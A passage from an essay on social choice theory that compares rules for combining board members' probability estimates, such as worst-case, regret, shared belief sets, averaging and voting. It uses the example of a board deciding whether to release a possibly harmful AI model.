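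Mudekereza concludes that restricting the planner's choice of beliefs "will have no bite", which a later version softens to "may". The proposition does not support the stronger wording. It shows that adding mixtures has no effect on a board that already keeps every belief. Requiring the board to keep every belief can still have a large effect. On the original menu with λ = 100, the board would allow release if it could select a belief, but would hold the model back if it had to keep all four. The proposition does rule out the hope that a board that keeps every member's belief will reach a compromise.

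### Who decides under the worst-case rule

The table shows each policy's lowest expected value across the four beliefs, and the member whose belief produces it. The policy in the last row, withholding the model and funding defences against similar ones, comes from the previous section.

| Policy | Lowest expected value | Whose belief |
|---|---|---|
| Release | −23.00 | Civil-society group |
| Release with safeguards | −1.80 | Civil-society group |
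| Hold | 0 | All four |
| Withhold and fund defences | −0.59 | Developer |

On the original menu, the board holds the model back, as the civil-society group would have done alone. It would allow a release with safeguards only if the highest estimate were below 23%, and an unrestricted release only if it were below 4.8%. This rule gives the decision to the member with the highest estimate, whereas the selection rule gave it to the member with the lowest. Fear of misspecification strengthens the result. At λ = 20, safeguards score about −5.8 and unrestricted release about −76.

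The civil-society group loses this power once the board can fund defences. The group expects 11.3 from them, and the evaluator and the academic also prefer them to holding. The developer expects −0.59 because it thinks the money would almost certainly be wasted. This is the worst estimate, so the board rejects the defences. Another member's belief still rules out both kinds of release, so the board holds, although holding is now no member's first choice.

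Mudekereza remarks that keeping every belief is the worst restriction to impose on a planner who dislikes ambiguity, because she then faces more ambiguity than any member does. In the example, each member has at least one policy they are sure beats holding, but the board has none because it must satisfy all four beliefs at once.

The deadlock would ease if the board could blend policies, for instance by drawing lots between them. A 61% chance of safeguards and a 39% chance of defences has an expected value of about 3.3 whether the model is safe or harmful. No blend of the four policies has a better worst case, so the board would choose this one, and small changes in the members' estimates would not change that choice. Blending works here because safeguards do well in one state and defences in the other. It would not help with the original set of policies, because each of them is at least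 as good in the safe state as in the harmful one.

However, hedges of this kind can make agreement less meaningful. In an earlier working paper, *Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014) describe a fishing industry that supports an expensive defence against warming seas only because it fears the worst case. If a treaty gave its boats access to a neighbour's cooler waters, the industry would withdraw its support without learning anything new about the climate. They call this *spurious hedging*. A board might likewise drop its blend if a government had already paid for the defences.

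### Exaggeration and new members

On the original menu, no member gains by misstating its estimate if all four have the same aims. The board already does what the member with the highest estimate wants, and the others cannot lower that estimate by changing their own.

Members have an incentive to exaggerate when their aims differ from the board's. Suppose the civil-society group estimates a 15% probability of harm but values a safeguarded release at only 2 in the safe state, because it sees little benefit in the product. It expects −1.3 from safeguards and wants to hold the model back. The board, which values the same outcome at 6, would expect 2.1 at 15% and would require safeguards. If the group reported 25% instead, the board's score for safeguards would fall to −0.5 and it would hold the model back. The developer could not offset this by reporting a lower probability, since even an estimate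 of 0% would not change the worst case.

*Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) reviews some research in which people can misstate their aims as well as their beliefs. A board that takes its values from its members would have to watch for both.

The board's decision depends as much on who is appointed as on whether members are honest. Without the civil-society group, the highest estimate would be the academic's 10%, and the board would require safeguards, which are worth at least 3.4 under each of the remaining three beliefs. With the group, the board refuses the release. Adding a hundred members who all estimate 5% would not reverse the refusal, because a new member can only lower a policy's worst case or leave it unchanged.

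One remedy is to exclude estimates that nobody could reasonably hold, which Brunnermeier and colleagues allow when the planner already knows that a belief is wrong. But on the example board, a chair with the power to declare the 30% estimate unreasonable could choose between holding and safeguards. Keeping every belief was meant to prevent anyone from making that sort of choice.

### Weighing the worst case against the best

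A less severe rule takes account of a policy's highest expected value as well as its lowest:

score = α × lowest expected value + (1 − α) × highest expected value

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed this rule in 1951, with the same α for every policy. Danan and colleagues let α vary between policies and interpret it as a measure of ambiguity aversion. When α = 1, the board follows the worst-case rule, and when α = 0, it considers only the best case.

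With a constant α, the example board allows release if α is below about 0.13, requires safeguards if α is between about 0.13 and 0.76, and holds the model back if α is higher. The board requires safeguards over most of the range, so this looks like the compromise that the worst-case rule did not produce.

The board's decision is a compromise between only two members, because for all three policies the best case comes from the developer's 1% and the worst from the civil-society group's 30%. The board therefore acts as if it had a single probability of harm, equal to 1% plus α times 29 percentage points, or 15.5% at α = 0.5. The evaluator and the academic could move their estimates anywhere between 1% and 30% without affecting the decision, but a change in α could reverse it, so whoever sets α has more influence than either of them.

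If the menu includes the defences, the board no longer behaves as if it had a single probability of harm, because the group's belief gives the best case for defences and the developer's gives the worst. At α = 0.2, the board in effect treats harm as 6.8% likely when it scores release and 24.2% likely when it scores defences. Mudekereza objects to this dependence of beliefs on policies. Here it favours the defences, which score higher than every other policy until α reaches about 0.95.

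The weighted rule is also easier to manipulate than the strict one. With α = 0.5 and the original menu, the board requires safeguards, but the civil-society group would rather hold. By reporting 46% instead of 30%, the group could push the board's effective probability above 23% and make the board hold, even though all the members have the same aims. The developer has less room to push in the other direction because its estimate is already close to zero. Reporting 0% would lower the effective probability only from 15.5% to 15%.

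### Minimax regret

Leonard Savage suggested a different standard, which compares each policy with the alternatives. A policy's *regret* under a belief is the gap between its expected value and that of the best policy on the menu under the same belief. At the developer's 1%, for example, release is worth 8.9 and safeguards 5.74, so the regret for safeguards is 3.16. The board finds each policy's largest regret across the members' beliefs and chooses the policy with the smallest one.

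| Policy | Largest regret, original menu | Largest regret, with defences added |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 23.00 (civil-society group) | 34.30 (civil-society group) |
| Release with safeguards | 3.16 (developer) | 13.10 (civil-society group) |
| Hold | 8.90 (developer) | 11.30 (civil-society group) |
| Withhold and fund defences | – | 9.49 (developer) |

On the original menu, the board requires safeguards without anyone having to choose an α. Neither the developer nor the civil-society group gets its first choice, so neither is a dictator. They do limit each other, because release looks reckless under the group's belief and holding looks wasteful under the developer's.

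The two members with the middle estimates, the evaluator and the academic, still don't affect the board's choice. The value of the best policy is convex in the probability of harm, and the value of any particular policy is linear in it, so the gap between them is always largest at the lowest or highest estimate. Both members favour the policy the board chooses, but the board would have chosen it even if both had put the probability of harm at 2%.

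A member could still change the board's decision by exaggerating, but would have to exaggerate more than under the weighted rule with α = 0.5. The civil-society group would have to report a probability of harm of about 58% before the regret for safeguards exceeded the 8.9 for holding. A fifth member who sincerely believed the probability was 60% would also lead the board to hold the model back.

A more serious weakness is that the ranking of two policies can depend on whether a third is available. On the original menu, safeguards have a smaller maximum regret than holding. Once the defences are available, the best policy for the group at 30% is worth 11.3 instead of 0, which adds 11.3 to that group's regret for every other policy. Holding now ranks above safeguards, and the defences rank above both. If the defences then lost their funding and the board moved to the next policy on its list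 without recalculating, it would hold back a model that it would have released with safeguards if the defences had never been considered.

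## When unanimity requires a shared belief

The unanimity condition used so far covers only policies on which the members' aims agree, and it lets the board use any probability of harm between the members' lowest and highest estimates. A stricter condition would require the board to follow its members whenever they all prefer one policy to another, even if their aims differ. The board could then not adopt a belief that one of its members rules out, unless it ignored that member altogether. Whether it has to ignore anyone depends on how far the members' belief sets overlap.

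### Members with a single belief each

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, studied groups whose members each have one precise belief. The group forms its belief from the members' beliefs alone and its values from their values alone, then maximises expected value. They required the group to adopt any belief that all its members hold, and never to choose a policy if every member would prefer another one. Only dictatorial methods of combining beliefs meet both requirements, meaning that the group always takes its belief from one particular member.

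Their theorem concerns methods that have to work for every possible combination of members, so a particular board could still be an exception. Mongin (1993), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, the working paper behind his 1995 article, ruled out most such exceptions by considering one fixed set of members at a time. If the members' beliefs are independent, meaning that nobody's belief is a combination of the others', some form of dictatorship follows. The same happens if their aims are independent. Mongin later compared such results to Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting, in which a few mild conditions also lead to a dictator.

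Mongin also tried a stronger requirement, under which the board must follow one member's preference if all the others are indifferent. Even a dictatorship violates it, because when the dictator is indifferent between two policies, so is the board, even if another member prefers one of them. When members have independent beliefs or aims, there is then usually no solution.

According to Brandl (2020), Mongin's main result is that the group's preferences must match one member's unless all members have the same belief or the same aims. The members of the original example board had the same aims, so the board could use any probability from 1% to 30%. Mongin's own version has slightly more exceptions, since compromises may also exist when one member's belief or aims are a combination of the others'.

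To see what goes wrong when aims differ, suppose each member of the example board also cares about an issue that no other member cares about. The developer wants a tax credit, the evaluator wants a larger budget, the academic wants access to the developer's data, and the civil-society group wants a grant. Each member's value for an outcome is its figure in the original table plus the value of whatever it gets on its own issue. None of the three original policies affects these issues, so the values in the table stay the same.

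Danan and colleagues call this condition *c-diversity*. Each member must have a preference between some two outcomes that all the other members are indifferent between, so no two members can have identical or exactly opposite aims. Mudekereza considers the condition very restrictive, but I expect most real boards to meet it, because each organisation has a budget that the others don't care about.

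Suppose someone offers to tie the developer's tax credit to the model's safety. The developer would gain 5 if the model is safe and lose 95 if it is harmful. The developer puts the probability of harm at 1%, so it expects to gain 4 and wants the deal. The other members don't care either way. Because no member objects, the board can't object either. If the board gives the developer's aims any weight, it must judge this bet, and every other bet on the tax credit, as the developer does, so the board must also put the probability of harm at 1%.

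The same argument applied to bets on the civil-society group's grant requires the board to use 30%. The board can't use both figures, so it has to give zero weight to the aims of at least one of the two members. With four different estimates, only one member can keep any weight, and that member becomes a dictator over the board's aims as well as its beliefs. This is worse than the selection rule, which at least leaves the board free to take everyone's aims into account.

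The board can't meet the stricter standard by keeping all four estimates. Danan and colleagues prove that if every member has a precise belief, a board that meets this standard must have one too. Each belief in the board's set would have to pass both the tax credit test and the grant test, and no belief passes both.

The weak point of the argument is the tax credit. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows how much depends on such bets. The paper replaces full unanimity with two weaker requirements. The board must respect unanimous preferences when the outcomes are certain, and it must defer to a member on matters that affect only that member, such as the colour of her shirt. These two requirements are enough to impose the same restrictions on the board's aims and beliefs.

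The board has to use one belief for everything. If it lets the developer bet its own tax credit on its own estimate, which seems reasonable, it also defers to the developer about the risk to the public. A board could sensibly refuse to base its belief about public risk on an imaginary private bet, but it would then have to give up the stricter standard, which protects it from adopting a belief that some members reject.

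### Belief sets that overlap

The outlook is better if members admit they are unsure. As before, the unanimity condition counts only preferences that hold under every belief in a member's set. Danan and colleagues explain why in their 2014 working paper. If some members are sensitive to ambiguity and members' aims differ, a board cannot respect all unanimous preferences without a dictator, even if everyone has the same beliefs. Preferences that hold under every belief avoid this problem because they don't depend on a member's attitude to ambiguity.

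With c-diversity, their theorem states that the board meets the condition if and only if

u₀ = Σ θᵢuᵢ + γ, and Q₀ ⊆ the intersection of all Qᵢ with θᵢ > 0

Here u₀ is the board's utility function, uᵢ is member *i*'s, θᵢ is the weight on that member's aims (never negative, and not all zero), and γ is a constant that doesn't affect any ranking. The second part, which is the important one, is that every belief the board finds plausible must also be plausible to every member whose aims have any weight.

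The bet on the tax credit shows why. Suppose the developer puts the probability of harm between 0.5% and 3%. The bet breaks even at 5%, so the developer expects to gain under every belief in its range. If the board's set included 10%, the board would expect to lose 5 under that belief and could not endorse the bet. The board must therefore either drop the 10% or give the developer's aims no weight.

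In Danan and colleagues' climate example, suppose the French range is 10% to 50% instead of 10% to 30%, so that it overlaps with the British range of 40% to 60%. The European Commission may then use only the probabilities that both governments accept, 40% to 50%, which is a narrower range than either government's.

A shared belief also removes the incentive to bet. If two members both find 10% plausible, no bet that only transfers value between them can look profitable to both under all their beliefs, because at 10% one member's expected gain is the other's expected loss. Joe and Bob wanted to bet on the pillow because they had no belief in common. Nakamura points out that economists studying markets found the same condition, that people with belief sets have no reason to bet against each other if and only if they share a belief.

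The table gives each member of the example board a range around its best estimate.

| Member | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1% | 0.5–3% |
| Government evaluator | 5% | 2–10% |
| Academic | 10% | 2–25% |
| Civil-society group | 30% | 10–50% |

No probability lies in all four ranges, so the board has to leave out a member to find a shared belief. Only the developer's and the civil-society group's ranges don't overlap, so leaving out either of them is enough. If the board leaves out the group, the remaining members share the range from 2% to 3%, and the board allows release. If it leaves out the developer, they share only 10%, where the evaluator's range ends and the group's begins, and the board requires safeguards.

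The theorem doesn't determine which of them to leave out. If the board used the selection rule, it would leave out the civil-society group, because the best policy would be worth 7.8 at 2% and only 3.4 at 10%. If no two ranges overlapped, the board would have to ignore all but one member. Mudekereza lists this case as a second impossibility result.

### How overlap favours narrow ranges

Suppose the civil-society group decides that it can't rule out a probability as low as 2.5%, though its best estimate is still 30%. All four members now consider probabilities from 2.5% to 3% possible, so the board no longer has to ignore anyone. It allows release, which is worth at least 6.7 in this range, while safeguards are worth at most 5.35.

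Suppose instead that the group keeps its original range and the developer admits that the probability could be as high as 12%. The only shared belief is then 10%, and the board requires safeguards, which are worth 3.4, compared with −1 for release. In both cases, one member admitted more doubt without changing its best estimate, and the board moved to a belief that suited the other member better.

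These decisions assume that the board does not fear misspecification. With λ = 100, it would require safeguards even at 2.5%, where safeguards score about 5.3 and release scores about 5.1.

A shared belief must lie within every member's range, including the narrowest. When the group widened its range, the narrowest was the developer's, at only 2.5 percentage points wide. When the developer widened its range instead, the narrowest was the evaluator's, and the board's belief of 10% was much closer to the evaluator's best estimate than to the group's. A member with a narrow range therefore can't be moved far from its best estimate, but one with a wide range may be.

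Release is the best policy at any probability of harm below about 4.8%, and the developer's whole range lies below that. So if the board meets the condition and gives the developer's aims any weight, it will allow release, whatever the other members believe. A civil-society group whose whole range lay above 23% could likewise force the board to hold the model back. If both members were that sure, the board could meet the condition only by giving no weight to the aims of one of them.

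In the extreme case, a member has a single belief. Danan and colleagues observe that the board must either give that member no weight or adopt its belief, in which case the member forces its "certitude" on everyone else. If the developer insisted on exactly 2.5%, the civil-society group widened its range to include that figure, and the other two kept theirs, the board would have to use 2.5%.

A member that cared only about influence would therefore report a range just wide enough to overlap with the others'. This is risky because a slightly too narrow range leaves no shared belief, and the board may then exclude that member. A developer might take that risk if it expected the board to find it harder to exclude a developer than a civil-society group.

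The outcome also depends on the ends of the ranges, which are probably harder to estimate than the middle. If the group's range started at 3.1% instead of 2.5%, there would be no shared belief. It is hard to imagine what evidence could lead someone whose best estimate is 30% to consider 2.5% plausible but not 2.4%.

Having an ally on the board can weaken a member's position. Suppose the academic and the civil-society group have the same aims, so neither has an issue of its own, while the other two members still do. The condition then applies to the two allies as a block, and the board may use any mixture of their beliefs. Their combined range is 2% to 50%, which overlaps with the other members' ranges between 2% and 3%. Because the academic finds figures as low as 2% plausible, the board can now take everyone's aims into account and still allow release, disregarding the group's belief that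 nothing below 10% is plausible.

### Sets that meet at a single belief

The board must still choose a belief from the shared range. If it uses the selection rule on the range from 2.5% to 3%, it will adopt 2.5%, at which release is worth 7.25. Mudekereza describes this as a sequential procedure in which the planner first combines the members' aims, then considers only the beliefs shared by the members whose aims have some weight.

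The selection rule has nothing left to choose if the members' sets meet at exactly one belief. Mudekereza's possibility result describes when this happens. Each member has a reference belief qᵢ and treats as plausible every belief *q* that is close enough to it:

R(qᵢ||q) ≤ ηᵢ

Mudekereza calls this set an *entropy ball*. Its radius ηᵢ is larger when the member is less confident in the reference belief. By the theorem, if every member has the same radius, the balls meet at a single belief for exactly one value of that radius, and this belief is a mixture of the reference beliefs. The result also holds for a wider family of distances, called Bregman divergences.

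The distances from the developer's estimate of 1% and the civil-society group's 30% are equal at a probability of harm of about 12.9%. For the two sets to meet there, the radius has to be about 0.10. The developer's set then runs from almost zero to 12.9%, and the group's from 12.9% to about 52%. The shared belief puts a weight of about 59% on the developer's estimate and 41% on the group's. At 12.9%, the board requires safeguards, which are worth about 2.7.

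This is a compromise, which neither the selection rule nor the worst-case rule produced on the original menu, but equal confidence gives the developer more influence than the group. The entropy balls put the shared belief below 15.5%, the simple average of the two estimates, because relative entropy makes a given gap in percentage points count for more near zero.

Adding the evaluator and the academic does not change the shared belief. With a radius of 0.10, the balls around their estimates both include 12.9%, so all four balls still meet there. The evaluator could raise its estimate from 5% to 20% without changing the shared belief. Mudekereza describes the social belief as a combination of all the reference beliefs with a unique set of weights, but with four estimates and only two states, many sets of weights produce 12.9%. Only the lowest and highest estimates determine where the balls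 meet.

The compromise also works only if the members have exactly the right amount of doubt. If the radius is 0.09, the developer's set ends at 11.8% and the group's starts at 13.6%, so they don't overlap and the board has to ignore one of them. If the radius is 0.11, the sets overlap from 12.3% to 13.7%, and the board again has to choose. Nothing about a real board would make its members' doubts match the required radius, especially since that radius depends on their estimates. If the group lowered its estimate to 20%, the required radius would change for everyone.

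A slightly larger radius does little harm in the example, because safeguards are the best policy at every probability from 4.8% to 23%. The method of choosing matters more as the overlap grows, even though the members' best estimates stay the same. Once the radius exceeds about 0.22, the shared range includes probabilities above 23%, so the board holds the model back under the worst-case rule. Once the radius exceeds about 0.34, the range also includes probabilities below 4.8%, and the board allows release under the selection rule.

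With a wider overlap, the board may also judge different policies by different beliefs. Mudekereza shows that this happens when a planner has to use the whole shared range. At a radius of 0.2, that range is about 8.2% to 21.6%. If the menu includes the defences against similar models, a board using the worst-case rule judges safeguards at 21.6%, where they are worth about 0.4, and the defences at 8.2%, where they are worth about 2.4, so it funds the defences.

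The members' radii don't have to be equal for the sets to meet at one belief. The next table shows three ways this can happen for the developer's 1% and the group's 30%, assuming the other two members also find the shared belief plausible.

| Developer's radius | Group's radius | Only shared belief | Weight on developer's estimate | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.017 | 0.383 | 4% | 90% | Release |
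| 0.101 | 0.101 | 12.9% | 59% | Release with safeguards |
| 0.243 | 0.006 | 25% | 17% | Hold |

The members' best estimates are 1% and 30% in every row, but the board makes three different decisions because the members' confidence varies between rows. This agrees with another of Mudekereza's propositions, that as a member's radius grows, its weight falls and the combined weight of the other members rises.

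However, changing only one radius doesn't simply shift the weights. If both radii start at 0.101 and the developer's rises to 0.12, the sets, which met at one point, now overlap from 12.9% to 14.6%. A board that applies the worst-case rule to the whole overlap will judge release at 14.6%, which is closer to the group's estimate, as the proposition suggests. But a board that uses the selection rule on the original menu will stay at 12.9%, so the developer's greater uncertainty doesn't move the board toward the group's estimate.

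Mudekereza justifies giving less weight to unsure members by arguing that a large radius signals less knowledge. The planner also benefits, because she prefers smaller belief sets. Neither reason shows that the confident member is more likely to be right. For example, an evaluator that ran extra tests and got surprising results might widen its range, while a developer that ran fewer tests might leave its own unchanged.

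A member with a radius of zero would act as a dictator, and a member with an infinite radius would have no influence on the board's belief. Mudekereza calls both outcomes undemocratic and proposes requiring every radius to be above zero and below infinity. That wouldn't help much here, because the developer's radius of 0.017 meets the requirement and still gives its estimate a weight of 90%.

The 2025 version of the paper presents diverse aims and some common beliefs as conditions that make it possible again to combine beliefs. In the abstract of the 2026 revision, Mudekereza writes that resolving the impossibility "would require assuming" these conditions. The newer wording seems fairer because the sets have to fit together so precisely to produce a single compromise.

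### Beliefs that are more or less plausible

In all of these results, a member finds a belief either plausible or not. The developer treats 3% as plausible and 3.1% as irrelevant, and 3% counts as much as its best estimate of 1%. A more natural assumption would be that plausibility fades with distance from the best estimate.

Nakamura allows for this by giving each member a function *c* that assigns a number to every belief. The most plausible beliefs have a *c* of zero, and less plausible ones have higher values. A member prefers policy *f* to policy *g* if, for every belief *p*,

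E_p[u(f)] + c(p) ≥ E_p[u(g)]

Under some beliefs, *f* may do worse than *g*, but by no more than the value of *c* at that belief. If *c* takes only the values zero and infinity, the member has an ordinary belief set, and Nakamura's theorem yields the intersection result of Danan and colleagues, with a much simpler proof.

Nakamura proves that gradual plausibility makes agreement harder, even though no member rules out another's belief completely. When members have diverse aims, a board can give weight to every member only if there is a belief that all of them rank as *most* plausible. If the evaluator's most plausible belief is 5% and the academic's is 5.1%, the board has to ignore one of them, however similar their views are otherwise.

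Small bets show why. Suppose the developer ranks a 1% chance of harm as most plausible and has a *c* of 3 at 10%. In the earlier bet on its tax credit, it gained 5 if the model was safe and lost 95 if it was harmful. At 10%, the expected loss is 5, which is more than 3, so the developer has no clear preference for the bet. If the stakes are a hundred times smaller, the expected loss at 10% is only 0.05, which is less than 3, so the developer accepts. Shrinking the stakes further makes every belief except 1% irrelevant. For small enough bets, each member behaves as if it had a single belief, and the conflict between precise beliefs returns.

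This is a serious problem for the compromise at 12.9%. In Mudekereza's possibility result, a member's reference belief counts no more than a belief at the edge of her set. If the members of the example board preferred their reference beliefs even slightly, they would have no most plausible belief in common, and the board would ignore someone no matter how large the radius was.

The preferences of Nakamura's members can be intransitive because small losses add up, which might make one doubt the result. For example, the developer may accept one policy change that loses 2 at 10% and then another that also loses 2, but reject the two together because they lose 4. Nakamura argues that representing gradual plausibility requires some such violation. Requiring the board itself to be transitive doesn't restore agreement, since the board must still hold beliefs that every member with any weight considers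 most plausible.

It is an open question whether a weaker unanimity condition would help. Danan and colleagues' solution, which limits the condition to policies on which all members' aims agree, is hard to apply here. The values of *c* depend on the scale of the utility function, so the board can't combine members' beliefs separately from their aims, as it could with ordinary belief sets.

### Respecting what members leave undecided

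Members with wide ranges will often have no clear preference, and in those cases the unanimity condition doesn't take them into account. The principle in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* is that a board should leave undecided whatever its members leave undecided, so a member's lack of preference counts as information.

To show why this fails when aims conflict, the paper describes two politicians, Ann and Bob, who are considering a reform whose effects depend on which of two states holds. Both put the probability of the first state at anywhere from 20% to 80%. With the reform, Ann would gain 30 in the first state and lose 70 in the second, while Bob would lose 70 in the first and gain 30 in the second. The status quo is worth 0 to both. Neither can say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because Ann expects to gain 10 from the reform if the probability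 is 80%, and Bob expects to gain 10 if it is 20%. Under the principle, the board therefore can't say so either.

But a board that gives Ann and Bob equal weight values the reform at −20 in both states, so it should clearly prefer the status quo. Ann and Bob share a belief set, but their doubts come from opposite ends of it. The paper proves that when aims are diverse, the board can follow the principle only by counting a single member's aims or counting only members who share one precise belief.

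The weaker version of the principle applies only to policies on which the members' aims agree. It implies that however we choose one plausible belief from each member, the board's belief set must include at least one mixture of the chosen beliefs. If we choose the same belief from every member, the only possible mixture is that belief, so the board must keep every belief that all its members share.

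A board could adopt this weaker principle together with Danan and colleagues' full unanimity condition, which allows it to use only shared beliefs. On the example board, the two requirements are compatible whenever a shared belief exists, and together they require the board's belief set to be the whole shared range.

Whether the board selects one belief from the shared range or keeps the whole range can change its decision. Suppose the developer admits that the probability of harm could be as high as 12%, and the civil-society group admits that it could be as low as 2.5%. The shared range is then 2.5% to 10%. Under the selection rule, the board would adopt 2.5% and allow release. If it has to keep the whole range and judges each policy by its worst case, it would require safeguards, because they are worth at least 3.4, while release would be worth −1 at 10%.

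## Averaging and voting as alternatives

The board needs a shared belief only if it has to follow every unanimous preference. If it can set aside agreements that rest on conflicting beliefs, it can average its members' estimates or take a vote, as many committees already do.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

The developer and the civil-society group both favour the public trial of a model, a case of spurious unanimity. Suppose a trial that goes well is worth 10 to the developer and −10 to the group, while one that ends in an accident and a ban is worth −100 to the developer and 40 to the group. Having no trial is worth 0 to both. The developer puts the probability of harm at 1%, so its expected value from the trial is 8.9. The group puts the probability at 30%, so its expected value is 5. If they swapped beliefs, both would oppose the trial, because the expected value would be −23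 for the developer and −9.5 for the group.

Mongin (2015, written in 1997) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that a planner need not follow this kind of agreement, because she needs reasons for her decision and a preference is not in itself a reason. The members' reasons are their probabilities and values, which conflict here, so their agreement gives the board no case for or against the trial. Such agreements are also easy to find. Savage's axioms imply that if two people's probabilities differ at all, and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, they will agree on infinitely many choices for opposite reasons.

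*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes that a unanimous preference should count only if a single belief could justify it for everyone. The trial fails this test because the developer would want it only if the probability of harm were below about 9%, and the group would want it only if that probability were above 20%.

### Why restricted unanimity leads to an average

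Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, require the board to respect only agreements that do not depend on conflicting beliefs. If all members are indifferent between two policies and agree on the probabilities of each policy's outcomes, the board must be indifferent too. They prove that the board meets this condition exactly when its belief is a weighted average of the members' beliefs and its aims are a weighted sum of the members' aims. Such a board also respects unanimous preferences that rest on identical aims, so this needs no separate assumption.

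The proof begins with an event to which every member gives a probability of 50%. Each member is then indifferent between a prize for the event happening and the same prize for it not happening. The board must be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of 50%. The argument can be extended to all events because the theorem assumes that states can be divided as finely as necessary, for instance by combining "safe" and "harmful" with the results of a random draw. The board's probability for an event can depend only on the members' probabilities for it, and must be a weighted sum of them with weights that add up to one.

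However, the theorem does not guarantee a compromise. The developer could have a weight of one and everyone else zero, making it a belief dictator again. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge this and note that stronger conditions would make every weight positive. Without them, some weights could be negative. Billot and Qu (2021), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, rule out negative weights with a different condition, which counts unanimous preferences only under beliefs the board could consider reasonable.

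An approximate average is possible without restricting unanimity if the members' aims are close. Under Mongin's impossibility theorem, one member is a dictator however slightly the members' aims differ. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento 2026) shows that the dictatorship over beliefs disappears if the board may depart a little from unanimity. Suppose every member's value for every outcome is within 1 point of the developer's. The average of the members' expected values for a policy is then within 1 point of the policy's expected value under the developer's aims and the average belief, 11.5%. At 11.5%, safeguards are worth 3.01, holding 0 and release −2.65, so differences in aims this small can't change the board's choice.

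A board that used the average belief and the developer's aims might still override a unanimous preference, but never in favor of a policy that it scored more than 2 points higher than the one everyone preferred. It would be using the developer's aims to represent everyone's. That is harmless only while the members' aims are close, which is unlikely if the developer expects large revenues from a release.

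### Averages, the median and votes in the example

The 11.5% used so far is the *arithmetic average* of the four estimates. The board could instead average the logarithms of the members' odds of harm (the probability of harm divided by the probability of safety) and convert the result back into a probability, which gives about 6.6%. With only two states, harm and safety, this is the same as taking the *geometric average* of the members' probabilities for each state and rescaling the results to add up to one. The 6.6% is lower than the arithmetic average because the developer's 1% is far below the other estimates on a logarithmic scale. The median, halfway between the two middle estimates, is 7.5%.

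| Method | Probability of harm | Best policy, original menu | Best policy, with defences added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic average | 11.5% | Safeguards (3.0) | Defences (3.7) |
| Average of log-odds | 6.6% | Safeguards (4.3) | Safeguards (4.3) |
| Median | 7.5% | Safeguards (4.1) | Safeguards (4.1) |

On the original menu, all three methods lead the board to require safeguards, and so does a vote. Everyone except the developer prefers safeguards to release, and everyone except the civil-society group prefers safeguards to holding, so safeguards win both votes 3 to 1.

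The methods lead to different choices when the defences against similar models are added to the menu. These defences are better than safeguards if the probability of harm is above about 10.4%. The group's 30% estimate raises the arithmetic average to just above that, so the board funds the defences, although three of its four members would rather require safeguards. Under the median or a vote, the board keeps the safeguards. Under all three methods, the board's probability of harm stays the same when the menu changes, unlike under the selection rule.

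Mudekereza's planner, who distrusts mixed beliefs, would reject all three figures in the table because none of them is a member's own estimate. Voting avoids this objection because each member judges the policies by her own belief and the board doesn't need a shared one. This assumes all four members vote, although those who dislike ambiguity may prefer to abstain. The median also avoids this objection when the number of members is odd, because it is then one member's own estimate.

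But a vote on policies can pass a policy that members support for incompatible reasons. If only the developer and the civil-society group voted on the public trial, it would pass by 2 to 0. If they first agreed to use the midpoint of their estimates of the probability of harm, 15.5%, both would expect to lose from the trial. A board whose members have different aims therefore has a reason to vote on the probability of harm before considering policies.

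### Misreported estimates

The arithmetic average gives members a reason to exaggerate even if they all have the same aims. The civil-society group wants to hold the model back, which requires a board probability above about 23%. By reporting 77% instead of 30%, it can raise the average to just above this threshold. The median would stay at 7.5%, because the group's estimate is already the highest and raising it doesn't affect the middle two estimates.

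The other members can't stop the group by exaggerating in the opposite direction. If they all reported 0% and the group reported 100%, the average would be 25%, and the board would still hold the model back. The developer can't secure a release in the same way, because reporting 0% would lower the average only to 11.25%.

*Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* analyses this problem as a game in which members with the same aims but different beliefs report their probabilities, and society uses the arithmetic average to divide an investment between two states. For a standard choice of aims, when no member could do better by changing only their own report, the average report equals the median of the members' true beliefs combined with a few fixed "phantom" beliefs. With four members, the phantoms are 25%, 50% and 75%. For the example board the result would be 25%, higher than three of its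 four members think reasonable. The board chooses from three policies rather than dividing an investment in any proportion, but it would still end up holding the model back.

Averaging log-odds shifts the advantage to the developer. If it reported 0.2% instead of 1%, the board's figure would fall from 6.6% to about 4.5%, and the board would allow release. The group would have to report more than 99% to make the board hold. Outsiders would probably notice such an extreme claim but might well miss the difference between 1% and 0.2%. A report of exactly 0% would make the board's probability zero whatever the other estimates were, unless another member reported 100%, which would leave the average undefined.

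The median resists exaggeration better but is sensitive to appointments. If two new members shared the developer's estimate of 1%, the median would fall to 3%, and a board using it would allow release. The arithmetic average would fall only to 8%, so a board using the average would still require safeguards. A vote between release and safeguards would be tied at 3 to 3. Protecting the median or a vote from the developer's influence therefore requires controlling who chooses the members as well as checking what they report.

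### Evidence behind the estimates

An average can be wrong even if every member is honest and reasons well. Mongin illustrates this with an urn of mostly black balls. Suppose 10 of its 100 balls are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks each of them how likely it is that they drew the same colour. If both drew white, each answers 10%, the chance that the other also drew white. Someone who had drawn black would have answered 90%, so the observer can work out that both balls were white and the colours certainly match, but any average of the two answers is 10%.

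People may agree on a probability only because each lacks information that another has, a problem that Pivato and Tchouante (2024) call "complementary ignorance" in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*. The condition that Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler use requires the board to adopt the agreed probability even if they would all change their minds after sharing what they know.

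Overlapping evidence causes a related problem. Suppose the evaluator and the academic both started at 10%, and each lowered its estimate to 5% after a reassuring test. If they ran independent tests, the two results together should lower the probability to about 2.4%, which is low enough for release. If they both relied on the same test, it should stay at 5%, and adding safeguards is the better choice. Any average of 5% and 5% is 5%, so averaging can't distinguish between these cases, and the board has to ask where the estimates came from.

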